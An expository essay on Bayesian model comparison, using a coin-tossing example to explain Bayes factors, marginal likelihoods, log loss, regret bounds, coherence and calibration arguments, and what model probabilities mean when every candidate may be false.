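# Bayesian model comparison when the investigator's beliefs may be wrong

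## Priors, likelihoods and the Bayes factor

Bayesian model comparison is a statistical method for weighing rival explanations of the same data. An investigator writes down several candidate models, calculates how probable each one made the observed data, and shifts belief towards those that made the data more probable. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, credits the method to Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, who developed it in papers from 1919 onwards, and adds that Alan Turing independently designed related tests to break the Enigma cipher. Researchers now use it in genetics, ecology, psychology and many other fields.

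Most of the difficulties in Bayesian model comparison arise because the investigator has to supply the candidate models, and all of them may be wrong. These difficulties are hard to see without a few formulas, all of which can be illustrated with a coin.

### One coin, three candidates

Someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. Write θ for the coin's bias, meaning the probability of heads on any one toss, and assume that the tosses do not influence one another. The likelihood is the probability of the data at each value of θ:

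p(60 heads | θ) = C(100, 60) × θ⁶⁰ × (1 − θ)⁴⁰

Here C(100, 60), about 1.37 × 10²⁸, is the number of orders in which 60 heads and 40 tails can occur. The likelihood peaks at 0.081 when θ = 0.6, and is 0.0108 when θ = 0.5.

The prior is a probability distribution over θ that the investigator chooses before seeing the tosses. A candidate (or model) is one prior together with one likelihood. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) defines a model in the same way. Under this definition, two people who agree completely about how coins work but disagree about which biases are plausible hold different models.

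This example compares three candidates. The fair candidate fixes θ at 0.5, so it has no parameter to learn from the data. The wide candidate has a uniform prior, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The narrow candidate has a prior uniform between 0.5 and 0.7 and zero elsewhere. The wide and narrow candidates have the same likelihood and differ only in their priors.

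Within a candidate M, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over θ after the data D:

p(θ | D, M) = p(D | θ, M) × p(θ | M) / p(D | M)

For the wide candidate the posterior is a hump around 0.6, with 96 percent of its probability between 0.5 and 0.7. To forecast the next toss, the investigator averages over whatever uncertainty about θ remains. The result is the predictive distribution:

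p(next toss | D, M) = ∫ p(next toss | θ, M) × p(θ | D, M) dθ

With a uniform prior, this integral gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of another head after h heads in n tosses, which here is 61/102, or 0.598. This is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule has a poor reputation because Laplace illustrated it with the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, after 1,826,213 previous sunrises. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the rule follows directly from a uniform prior and independent trials. An objection to its answer is therefore an objection to at least one of those assumptions.

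### The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D | M), is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It is the probability that model M gives to the whole data set, averaged over the model's prior on θ. It matters a great deal when comparing models, although it does not affect which values of θ are more plausible within a single model.

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) × p(θ | M) dθ

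The fair candidate has only one value of θ, so its marginal likelihood is the likelihood at that value, 0.0108. Under the wide candidate, all 101 possible counts of heads, from 0 to 100, are equally probable, so its marginal likelihood is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The narrow candidate's prior covers only a fifth of the range, so it is five times as dense there as the wide candidate's. That fifth contains 96 percent of the area under the likelihood curve, so the narrow candidate's marginal likelihood is 5 × 0.96 × 1/101, or about 0.048.

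The Bayes factor is the ratio of two candidates' marginal likelihoods. As Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors*, multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is 1.1 for the fair candidate over the wide one, and 4.8 for the narrow candidate over the wide one. On the verbal scale that Kass and Raftery condense from Jeffreys, a value below 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3.2 to 10 is substantial, and above 100 is decisive. These thresholds are conventions, and Kass and Raftery also cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should reach odds of 1,000 before it settles a criminal case.

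A Bayes factor compares two candidates at a time. For a whole list M₁, M₂ and so on, Bayes' rule applied to the candidates themselves gives each one a posterior model probability:

p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

The p(Mₖ) are the prior probabilities of the candidates, a second layer of priors on top of those over θ. If the investigator starts with a third on each, the results are these:

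| Candidate | Prior on the bias | Marginal likelihood of 60 heads | Posterior model probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | exactly 0.5 | 0.0108 | 16% |
| Wide | uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0099 | 14% |
| Narrow | uniform from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.048 | 70% |

Recording the exact order of the tosses instead of only the number of heads does not change the comparison. The exact order is less probable under every candidate by the same factor of 1.37 × 10²⁸, which cancels in every ratio.

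### A product of one-step-ahead predictions

The integral makes the marginal likelihood look like a verdict that arrives all at once, when the data are complete. There is another way to compute it. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first member, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

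Each factor is the predictive probability of the observed toss, given the tosses before it. The marginal likelihood is therefore the product of these one-step-ahead predictive probabilities, the first of which is based on the prior alone.

Laplace's rule makes this easy to check by hand. For the sequence heads, tails, heads, the wide candidate assigns probability 1/2 to the first head, 1/3 to tails after one head, and 2/4 to heads after one of each, so the product is 1/12. For heads, heads, tails, the factors are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and the product is again 1/12. In general, a sequence of n tosses with h heads and t tails has probability h! t!/(n + 1)! under this candidate, a formula that *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also uses for its Bayesian coin predictor. The order of the tosses changes the individual forecasts but not their product. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*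 (Fong and Holmes, 2019) builds on this invariance to order.

Conversely, any probability distribution over whole sequences can serve as a step-by-step forecasting strategy, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains. Kass and Raftery conclude that the Bayes factor measures how much better one candidate forecast the data than another, whether or not either is true. This interpretation also applies to candidates that differ only in the prior. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) uses the Bayes factor to compare priors of quite different form, in models where each symbol depends on a variable number of the symbols immediately before it.

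### Why spread-out candidates lose

The product also shows where a candidate with a spread-out prior falls behind. The narrow candidate gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss and always stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The wide candidate starts at 0.5 and moves to 2/3 after a single head or 1/3 after a single tail. If 6 of the first 10 tosses are heads, the narrow candidate is ahead by a factor of 2.6 after the tenth. The other 90 tosses add only a further factor of 1.9, which brings the total to 4.8. By the end the two candidates make almost the same prediction, with the wide one giving heads a probability of 0.598 on toss 101 and the narrow one 0.599.

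The fair candidate, by contrast, leads the wide candidate by a factor of 2.3 after those first 10 tosses. But those tosses also give the wide candidate a rough estimate of the bias, so it predicts the remaining 90 better than the fair candidate does, by a factor of 2.1, and the two end up nearly equal.

This result requires no added penalty for complexity, because a candidate's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one. A candidate that allows many different outcomes therefore assigns less probability to each. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that this disadvantage arises as it does in the coin example, because a diffuse prior makes the first terms of the product small even if the posterior soon describes the data well.

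MacKay expresses the same penalty as a single number, the Occam factor, which is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value times this factor. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) gives an exact definition, the marginal likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood, so the factor never exceeds one. For the coin, the maximum likelihood is 0.081 under both the wide and the narrow candidate, but the Occam factor is 0.12 for the wide candidate and 0.59 for the narrow one. Each has one free parameter, so counting parameters would not distinguish them.

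The penalty can be enormous. MacKay considers the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11, which fit both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula exactly. If the starting number and the step are each equally likely to be any whole number from −50 to 50, the arithmetic rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/101², about 0.0001. The cubic formula has three coefficients, each a fraction with a numerator in the same range and a denominator up to 50, and gives the sequence a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds favour the arithmetic rule by about forty million to one, even with no prior preference for simple laws. Mattei distinguishes this effect from Jeffreys's "simplicity postulate", which gives simpler laws a higher prior probability p(Mₖ), though an investigator may apply both.

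The size of the penalty depends on the ranges MacKay picked. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that in one model, changing only the prior's scale can reverse the conclusion.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Products of a hundred small numbers are awkward to work with, so statisticians usually add their logarithms instead. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A forecaster who gives a 0.6 chance of heads has a log loss of 0.51 nats if the coin lands heads and 0.92 if it lands tails.

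If the coin's true bias is 0.6, that forecaster loses 0.673 nats per toss on average. This is the entropy of the coin, the expected log loss of someone who forecasts with the true distribution, and no other forecast has a lower expected loss. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 loses 0.693 nats whatever happens. The difference, 0.020 nats per toss, is the KL divergence, the extra expected log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For a coin with true bias p and a forecast q it is

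KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Under logarithmic scoring, the extra expected loss from announcing q when the true distribution is p is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, announcing 0.9 adds 0.31 nats per toss to the expected loss, about fifteen times as much as announcing 0.5, and a forecaster who declares heads certain incurs an infinite loss at the first tail. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) gives two technical reasons for the popularity of logarithmic scoring. It is local, meaning that only the probability given to the actual outcome counts, and it is strictly proper, meaning that only announcing the true distribution minimizes the expected loss.

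A candidate's total log loss over the 100 tosses, taken in order, is minus the logarithm of its marginal likelihood for that sequence. It comes to 69.31 nats for the fair candidate, 69.41 for the wide one and 67.84 for the narrow one, and the difference between any two totals is the logarithm of their Bayes factor. (Cross-validation uses the same loss but scores forecasts of held-out data.)

These totals explain the near tie between fair and wide. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.6 before every toss would have lost 67.30 nats. The fair candidate loses 2.01 more than that, an average of 0.020 nats per toss over 100 tosses. The wide candidate loses 2.10 more, mostly in the early tosses, when it has little data. The fair candidate's excess grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the wide candidate's grows far more slowly. With 120 heads in 200 tosses, the wide candidate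 would lead by 4.9 to 1.

### The list behind the formulas

The formula for a posterior model probability sums over the candidates that the investigator listed. Removing the narrow candidate from the list raises the probability of the fair one from 16 to 52 percent for the same tosses. Mattei interprets a posterior model probability as the probability that a candidate is true given the data, if one accepts the priors over candidates and parameters and assumes that one of the listed candidates is true. MacKay deliberately omits the sum from his formula because investigators often think of new models after the data have arrived, and he remarks that Bayes' theorem provides no way to invent them.

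Suppose the 60 heads all came first and the 40 tails all came after. Each of the three candidates assumes a constant bias and independent tosses, so each gives this sequence the same probability as any other sequence with 60 heads, and the posterior model probabilities stay at 70, 16 and 14 percent. Yet anyone who looked at the tosses would suspect that something had happened to the coin after toss 60. A fourth candidate could let the bias change once, with equal probability at any of the 99 gaps between tosses, and place separate uniform priors on the bias before and after the change. It gives the sequence a probability of about 4 in a million, which is about 10²⁴ times the 3.5 × 10⁻³⁰ given by the narrow candidate, the winner with 70 percent. This difference is absent from the original calculation only because the investigator had not thought of the fourth candidate.

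## What Bayesian updating guarantees and what it assumes

The investigator who never considered that the coin might change still applied Bayes' rule correctly. Several theorems describe what someone in that position can rely on. Their premises differ considerably, and the proofs are short enough to show where each premise is used.

### The best forecast, by the investigator's own beliefs

Write m for the distribution over data sets that the investigator's priors and likelihoods jointly imply, and q for any rival forecast. If the data really come from m, the extra expected log loss from using q is

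E_m[−ln q(D)] − E_m[−ln m(D)] = Σ m(D) × ln(m(D)/q(D)) = KL(m, q)

The KL divergence is never negative. Because ln x is at most x − 1, its negative is at most Σ m(D) × (q(D)/m(D) − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one. The same argument applies to each toss given the tosses before it.

The premise is in the subscript. The expectation is taken under m, which is what the investigator believes. If the data come from some other distribution p, the comparison becomes

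E_p[−ln m(D)] − E_p[−ln p(D)] = KL(p, m)

and nothing limits the size of this excess. It is infinite if the investigator gave probability zero to something that p allows.

David Wolpert's extended Bayesian formalism, from the 1990s, keeps the assumed and the actual distribution apart in the notation. Let f be the target that the learner is trying to find, h the hypothesis the learner settles on, d the data and C the cost of choosing h when f is true. The expected cost is

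E[C | d] = Σ C(f, h) × P(h | d) × P(f | d)

with the sum running over all f and h. The learner's assumptions, including any prior, affect only P(h | d). The other factor, P(f | d), is the actual distribution over targets given the data. A textbook proof that Bayesian learning is optimal puts the learner's own posterior in that place too. Wolpert leaves it free, so the learner does well only to the extent that the two factors match. (His no-free-lunch theorems come from averaging evenly over all targets.)

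Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, study the same mismatch for forecasters who act optimally for a distribution Q while the data follow P. They usually build Q by mixing a large family of distributions. The mixing weights need not express real knowledge, provided that P is in the part of the family they cover. For a countable set of outcomes and a bounded loss, one such mixture has expected average regret that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds for every computable P. Assuming that P is computable is much weaker than assuming that the forecaster's beliefs are correct, but the family must still contain P.

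### A strong prior on a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but an investigator is confident that it lands heads about 90 percent of the time and expresses this belief as a Beta(90,10) prior. The prior density is proportional to θ⁸⁹(1 − θ)⁹, where θ is the probability of heads, and has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.03. This prior is equivalent to having already seen 90 heads and 10 tails, so after h heads in n tosses the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is (90 + h)/(100 + n).

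Before the first toss, the investigator expects to lose 0.33 nats on it. The true expected loss is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for someone who forecasts 0.5. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the investigator's forecast is 140/200, or 0.70. If heads keep coming up half the time, the forecast falls to 0.60 after 300 tosses in total, 0.55 after 700 and 0.51 only after 3,900.

By toss 100 the investigator's cumulative log loss is 90.4 nats, 21 more than the fair candidate's. The prior gave exactly 50 heads a probability of about 5 in 100 billion. The investigator is nevertheless coherent throughout, because every forecast follows from the prior by Bayes' rule.

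### Finding the true candidate, if it is listed

Suppose the list contains the true distribution p, with a prior probability above zero, and a rival q. If the observations are independent, the average of ln(p/q) per observation approaches KL(p, q) by the law of large numbers. The Bayes factor in favour of p therefore grows roughly like e^(n × KL(p, q)), where n is the number of observations, and the posterior probability of p tends to one.

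A candidate with a small prior probability can still end up strongly favoured. After those 100 tosses, the Bayes factor for the fair candidate over the Beta(90,10) candidate is about 1.5 billion, so an investigator who had given the fair candidate one chance in a million would now favour it by 1,500 to 1. If its prior probability had been zero, no number of tosses could have raised it. If no candidate on the list is true, the posterior usually concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which may still be a poor approximation.

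The data must also be able to distinguish the candidates. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the narrow and wide candidates from the earlier example both include that value. Their Bayes factor settles near 5, the ratio of their prior densities at 0.6, so with equal starting odds the narrow candidate's posterior probability levels off near 83 percent.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts David Freedman's 1963 results on whether the posterior within a single candidate model converges on the true parameter value. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, it converges exactly when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true value. The Beta(90,10) prior meets this condition, so an investigator who starts with it eventually recovers. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors do not lead to convergence for typical true values.

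Models with very many parameters have a related problem. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, proves that if any procedure can find the parameters reliably, so can a Bayesian with any prior, for a set of parameter values that is almost certain under that prior. He calls this consistency only on the Bayesian's own terms. In high dimensions, that set can be strangely restrictive. If someone knows only that each of 1,000 parameters is between 0 and 1, and gives them independent uniform priors, those priors imply 99.9 percent certainty that the average of the first 500 is within 0.06 of the average of the last 500, which few people who choose such priors mean to claim.

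### A limit on regret for any data

The third guarantee needs no true distribution. Mix K candidates with equal weights, and let p_best be whichever of them turns out to give the data the highest probability:

m(D) = (1/K) × Σ pₖ(D) ≥ (1/K) × p_best(D)

−ln m(D) ≤ −ln p_best(D) + ln K

The proof takes no expectation over the data, so the bound holds even for a coin whose bias changes, or for data chosen by someone who wants the forecaster to fail. The total regret is at most 6.9 nats for a thousand candidates and 13.8 for a million, however long the data run. Ryabko (2019) notes in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* that the weights can be unequal. The regret against candidate k is then at most −ln wₖ, where wₖ is its weight, and the list of candidates can be countably infinite.

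For the three coin candidates, the limit is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the mixture finishes 0.74 nats behind the narrow candidate. With 60 heads followed by 40 tails, that gap is still 0.74 nats, but the mixture finishes about 56 nats behind the change-point candidate. The second gap can exceed the limit because the limit applies only to comparisons with listed candidates, and the change-point candidate was not listed.

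Regret bounds of this kind are central to machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's case against Bayesianism in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He likes them because they require no assumption about how the data arise. He also grants that ordinary Bayesian updating achieves the bound under log loss, while other losses lead to other update rules. Under log loss, then, Bayesians and frequentists recommend the same calculation but disagree about what justifies it.

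### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

The usual philosophical defence of Bayesianism rests on coherence. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, sets out the betting version. Your probability for an event is π if you would consider π a fair price for either buying or selling a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who values a ticket on heads at 0.60 and one on tails at 0.50 will pay 1.10 for the pair, collect 1 whatever happens, and lose 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A person's prices must obey the probability axioms to rule out every Dutch book, and extending the argument to bets that are called off under some condition yields the rule for conditional probabilities.

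Someone with the Beta(90,10) prior who prices a ticket on heads at 0.90 and a ticket on tails at 0.10 is safe from Dutch books, but anyone who sells them a heads ticket at that price gains 0.40 on average. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives a more extreme example of a coherent person, one who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

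A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. By the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald, every admissible rule is, under certain conditions, Bayesian for some prior or a limit of such rules. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each rule has a list of expected losses, one for each world. If rules may also randomise, the achievable lists form a convex set. An admissible rule's list lies on the lower boundary of this set, where a flat surface touches the set without cutting through it. The coefficients in the equation of that surface, rescaled to sum to one, are a prior, and the rule minimises the average loss under that prior.

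Steinhardt objects that this identifies all the local optima but doesn't help choose among them. For example, announcing 0.9 before every toss of the coin is an admissible rule, because no other rule does as well if the bias happens to be 0.9. With finitely many outcomes and log loss, Frey and colleagues show the stronger result that every forecasting policy is optimal for some distribution Q. Steinhardt prefers a rule near the global optimum, even if some Bayesian rule beats it, to a local optimum far from it. He favors minimax rules, which keep the worst-case loss as small as possible. He is also unmoved by the Dutch book argument, which he compares to telling a trader whose code is about to earn thousands of dollars to stop and check that no subset of the trades loses money.

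Ritov adds that the prior in the theorem depends on the loss function and the chosen procedure, so it need not match anyone's beliefs. In his view, the theorem is reassuring only to people whose software can run only Bayesian procedures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments under Steinhardt's essay that he sees Bayesianism as a "coherent background epistemology", not a toolbox of algorithms. He thinks that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation, and that people can use the method before they find it. He also argued that a principle that permits Dutch books must lead to some wrong answers, however much computing power is available. To change his mind, someone would have to show that the Bayesian rules can produce a wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He admitted that he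 understood the complete class theorem least of the arguments. His later essay, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, develops the same distinction between a law that good reasoning satisfies and a procedure for reasoning.

This seems right as a defence of the ideal, and Steinhardt's examples of hard computations do not count against it. But "well-calibrated prior knowledge" is a demanding condition that excludes the owner of the Beta(90,10) prior and every investigator whose list of models omits the true one. For them, the background epistemology is still coherent but does not guarantee good forecasts.

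### Certain of one's own calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each error (the outcome, scored 0 or 1, minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before. Under those beliefs, the average error therefore tends to zero with probability one as the number of days grows. The result also holds for any infinite selection of days, as long as the choice to include a day uses only information available beforehand. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that if forecasters don't learn each outcome before the next forecast, whether they should expect to be calibrated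 depends on further conditions.

Dawid illustrates how calibration can fail when a forecaster uses Laplace's rule on outcomes that depend on one another. Suppose that a coin repeats its last result 80 percent of the time. Half of all tosses are heads, so the forecasts settle near 0.5 and look perfectly calibrated overall. But among tosses that follow a head, 80 percent are heads. The forecaster gave such a lasting gap between forecast and frequency probability zero, and will go on forecasting about 0.5 indefinitely. Oakes (1985) constructs, for any forecasting system, a distribution under which calibration fails. Under this distribution, it rains with probability 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, and with probability 0.2 whenever the forecast is 0.8.

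Dawid considered his theorem destructive to the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would adjust after seeing a bad record, but a coherent forecaster has already ruled out that adjustment. He concluded that people should hold their own probability distributions as tentatively as they would an external forecasting system, and replace them when they fail. He conceded that this is incoherent and is not guaranteed to work better. Kadane was less troubled. He replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, and that nobody could write down the complete distribution the theorem assumes.

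Belot argues that this self-assurance amounts to mandatory arrogance. Suppose an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and must judge whether the number is rational. For every Bayesian agent, there are infinitely many sequences on which the agent's opinion never converges to the truth. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* calls the set of these sequences the agent's failure set. For agents who are open-minded in a certain sense, the typical sequence belongs to the failure set, yet every Bayesian agent assigns its own failure set probability zero.

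"Typical" has a topological meaning here. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set starts with. A set is negligible if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences lacking it form a negligible set. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which convergence is typical, and shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not.

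The charge's weak point is its notion of typicality. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the running proportion of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and hardly anyone expects a coin to behave like that. Bayesians can also avoid the charge by giving up countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add even across an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. Dawid's example needs no topology and is more worrying for a working statistician. A forecaster's certainty of success comes from the same prior whose quality is in doubt.

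### Missing data and the limits of the likelihood

An example by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov, later simplified by Larry Wasserman, tests these claims further. Robins and Wasserman (2012) present it in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, a reply to the economist Christopher Sims. Researchers have recorded 100,000 characteristics X for each of 1,000 people. They also want to know a yes-or-no fact Y about each person, but Y is expensive to measure, so they toss a biased coin for each person and measure Y only if the coin comes up R = 1. They choose the probability π(X) that R = 1 themselves, and never set it below some positive number δ. The function θ(x), the probability of "yes" for a person with characteristics x, is unknown, and the researchers want to estimate its average over the population, ψ.

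The characteristics can mislead. Suppose that half the population says yes with probability 0.8 and has a 0.9 chance of being measured, while the other half says yes with probability 0.2 and has a 0.1 chance. The true average is 50 percent, but 74 percent of the people measured say yes. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each measured "yes" by the chance of measuring it:

ψ̂ = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ × Rᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

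For a person with characteristics x, the expected value of a term is θ(x) × π(x)/π(x) = θ(x), so the estimate is right on average whatever θ is. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval that contains ψ with probability at least 1 − α for every possible θ. It extends √(ln(2/α)/(2nδ²)) either side of the estimate, which is 0.17 with 1,000 people, 95 percent coverage and no π below δ = 1/4.

A Bayesian multiplies a prior on θ by the likelihood. Since π is known, its values are constants in the likelihood and cancel, so the posterior does not depend on π unless the prior for θ does. Robins and Ritov proved in 1997 that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size is large enough to bring it close to ψ for every θ and π at once. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) concludes more generally that no method can be uniformly consistent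 here if it obeys the likelihood principle, on which the data matter only through the likelihood. Randomised controlled trials have this set-up because the experimenter always knows the selection probabilities, as *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) emphasises.

Bayesians have several answers. *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) attributes the problem to the prior in Wasserman's version, under which measuring one person reveals nothing about anyone else. With a million types of people and an independent uniform prior on each, the investigator is almost certain before seeing any data that ψ is very close to 0.5 (the prior standard deviation is about 0.0003). The proposed repair is a hierarchical prior, in which all the θ values come from one Beta distribution with unknown parameters, so that measuring one person does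 reveal something about the others. But this prior still ignores π, so in the two-group population above the estimate of ψ would settle near 0.74.

Sims proposed modelling the ratios Y × R/π directly and discarding the original data. One can also choose a prior for θ that depends on π. Robins and Wasserman agree that both approaches work, but call them "frequentist pursuit" because they are Bayesian methods designed to reproduce the frequentist answer. Another suggestion is to assume that θ is smooth, but with 100,000 characteristics this fails unless θ is assumed to be so smooth that the assumption itself causes a large bias. Some recent Bayesian methods use the selection probabilities explicitly. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) uses them to correct each draw from the posterior.

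The most direct defence of the ideal is in the discussion under *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a LessWrong post. One commenter compares the problem to digging for treasure on an island, where spies can observe some sites more easily than others. The commenter argues that if the sites dug so far give no information about the rest, a reasoner should not be learning the total. In the commenter's view, demanding a good answer for every θ amounts to assuming that an enemy placed the treasure after seeing where the spies were weak, and someone who suspects this should have a prior in which θ depends on π. Another commenter replies that such problems come up constantly without any enemy, and that almost any uneven selection will cause them.

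The second commenter is more nearly right about the statistics. The first also doubted that the frequentist estimate converges on ψ, but it does, for every θ. A random sample can be enough to estimate an average even when it is not enough to estimate the function being averaged. But the example does not meet Yudkowsky's test either, because a Bayesian with accurate prior knowledge of how θ relates to π will do well. The frequentist does well without that knowledge, which should matter to an investigator whose beliefs may be wrong.

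### Some prior is nearly as good as any predictor

Ryabko proves that, for any set of distributions over sequences with finitely many possible symbols and any predictor, Bayesian or not, there is a prior over the set whose mixture predicts almost as well as that predictor. This holds however large the set is and whichever member generates the data. Over n observations, the mixture's expected total log loss is higher by at most 8 log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term that grows like log log n. For a million observations, the main term is about 160 bits. The theorem establishes that such a prior exists, but the investigator still has to find it, and a prior based on the investigator's honest beliefs may well be a different one.

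The result also requires the source of the data to be in the set. Ryabko shows what can happen when it is not, treating the members of the set as experts and measuring regret against the best of them. The example uses the sequences of zeros and ones in which a tenth of the symbols are ones. Each sequence has its own expert, which gives a one probability 0.1 as long as the data follow that sequence, and predicts a third symbol forever after the first departure. When the data are one of these sequences, its expert loses 0.47 bits per symbol. A coin model with a bias of 0.1 has the same loss on all of them, but it is not one of the experts.

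A Bayesian mixture of the experts does much worse. It divides its weight among uncountably many sequences, and the weight left on those that agree with the data shrinks exponentially. On average this adds another 0.47 bits per symbol, bringing the loss to 0.94, barely better than guessing at even odds. The regret grows in proportion to the length of the data under every prior over the experts. A finite or countable list avoids this problem because each candidate can have a positive weight, so the −ln wₖ limit applies.

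Ryabko advises making the set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if some aspects of that process then remain unpredictable forever. One of his examples is a source whose distribution changes abruptly at arbitrary times. The forecaster can learn the distribution between changes but cannot predict when the next change will come. A prior over all possible sets of change points handles such data well.

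## What a model's probability means when the investigator chose the candidates

Investigators often cannot follow Ryabko's advice to enlarge the set of candidates until it includes the true process. Many know, before collecting any data, that every model they can write down is false. They calculate posterior model probabilities anyway, and it is hard to say what those numbers mean.

### The interpretive problem

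The philosopher Olav Vassend sets out the difficulty in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018). It has three premises:

1. A posterior model probability is the probability that a candidate is true.
2. The investigator is certain that every candidate on the list is false.
3. Under the probability axioms, anyone who is certain that a claim is false must give it probability zero.

The investigator's probability for every candidate should therefore be zero. The narrow coin candidate's 70 percent would then not express any belief the investigator holds. Setting the probabilities to zero doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

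Vassend's main example is a formula that gives a tropical storm's maximum wind speed as α × (1010 − pressure)ⁿ plus an error. The formula is derived from physically impossible idealisations, so no values of α and n make it true. Linguists who draw family trees of languages have the same problem, because their trees assume that languages split instantly and never influence each other again.

Some psychologists reply that models are neither true nor false, so investigators should report odds between models instead of probabilities. Vassend asks what odds of 5 to 1 could mean if neither model can be true.

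A related problem arises even when the candidates include the truth. Romeijn and van de Schoot (2008) point out that posterior model probabilities seem to make no sense for models that overlap. The wide and narrow coin candidates both allow a bias of 0.6, yet the calculation assumes that at most one of them is true. Romeijn and van de Schoot respond by reorganising the space of hypotheses. One way to do this is to read each prior as a claim about the coin's origin. The narrow candidate is then true if, for example, the coin came from a machine that produces coins with biases spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. This makes the candidates mutually exclusive, but hardly anyone who uses such a prior believes the coin was made that way.

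### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the list of candidate models relates to the investigator's beliefs. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*.

In the M-closed case, the true model is one of the candidates. Suppose a colleague has three computer programs, each simulating one of the coin candidates, and picks one at random and gives the investigator its output. The investigator can then literally believe that there is a 70 percent probability that the narrow program produced the data.

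In the M-complete case, the investigator has a full belief model that is not on the list. For example, an engineer might trust a detailed simulation of airflow that takes a week to run, and compare three simple formulas as substitutes for it. She doesn't believe any of the formulas is exactly right, but she can use the simulation to work out how well each should predict airflow.

In the M-open case, nobody can write down a belief model for the truth, so the investigator has no trusted simulation for judging the candidates. Voting is an example. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) remark in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that they have never seen a social science model that comes close to including all the systematic influences in the right form.

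### One prior for everything

The statistician Stephen Walker argued in 2013 that it is incoherent for investigators to compare separate models and choose a winner. For example, someone studying survival times might fit Weibull and lognormal distributions, two standard curves for lifetimes, each with its own prior. They then pick whichever does better and report its posterior as their conclusion.

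In the earlier coin comparison, an exactly fair coin had a posterior probability of 16 percent. An investigator who picks the narrow candidate and reports only its posterior gives an exactly fair coin probability zero. Applying Bayes' rule to the original beliefs instead gives an average over all three candidates, in which the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.58, compared with 0.60 under the narrow candidate alone.

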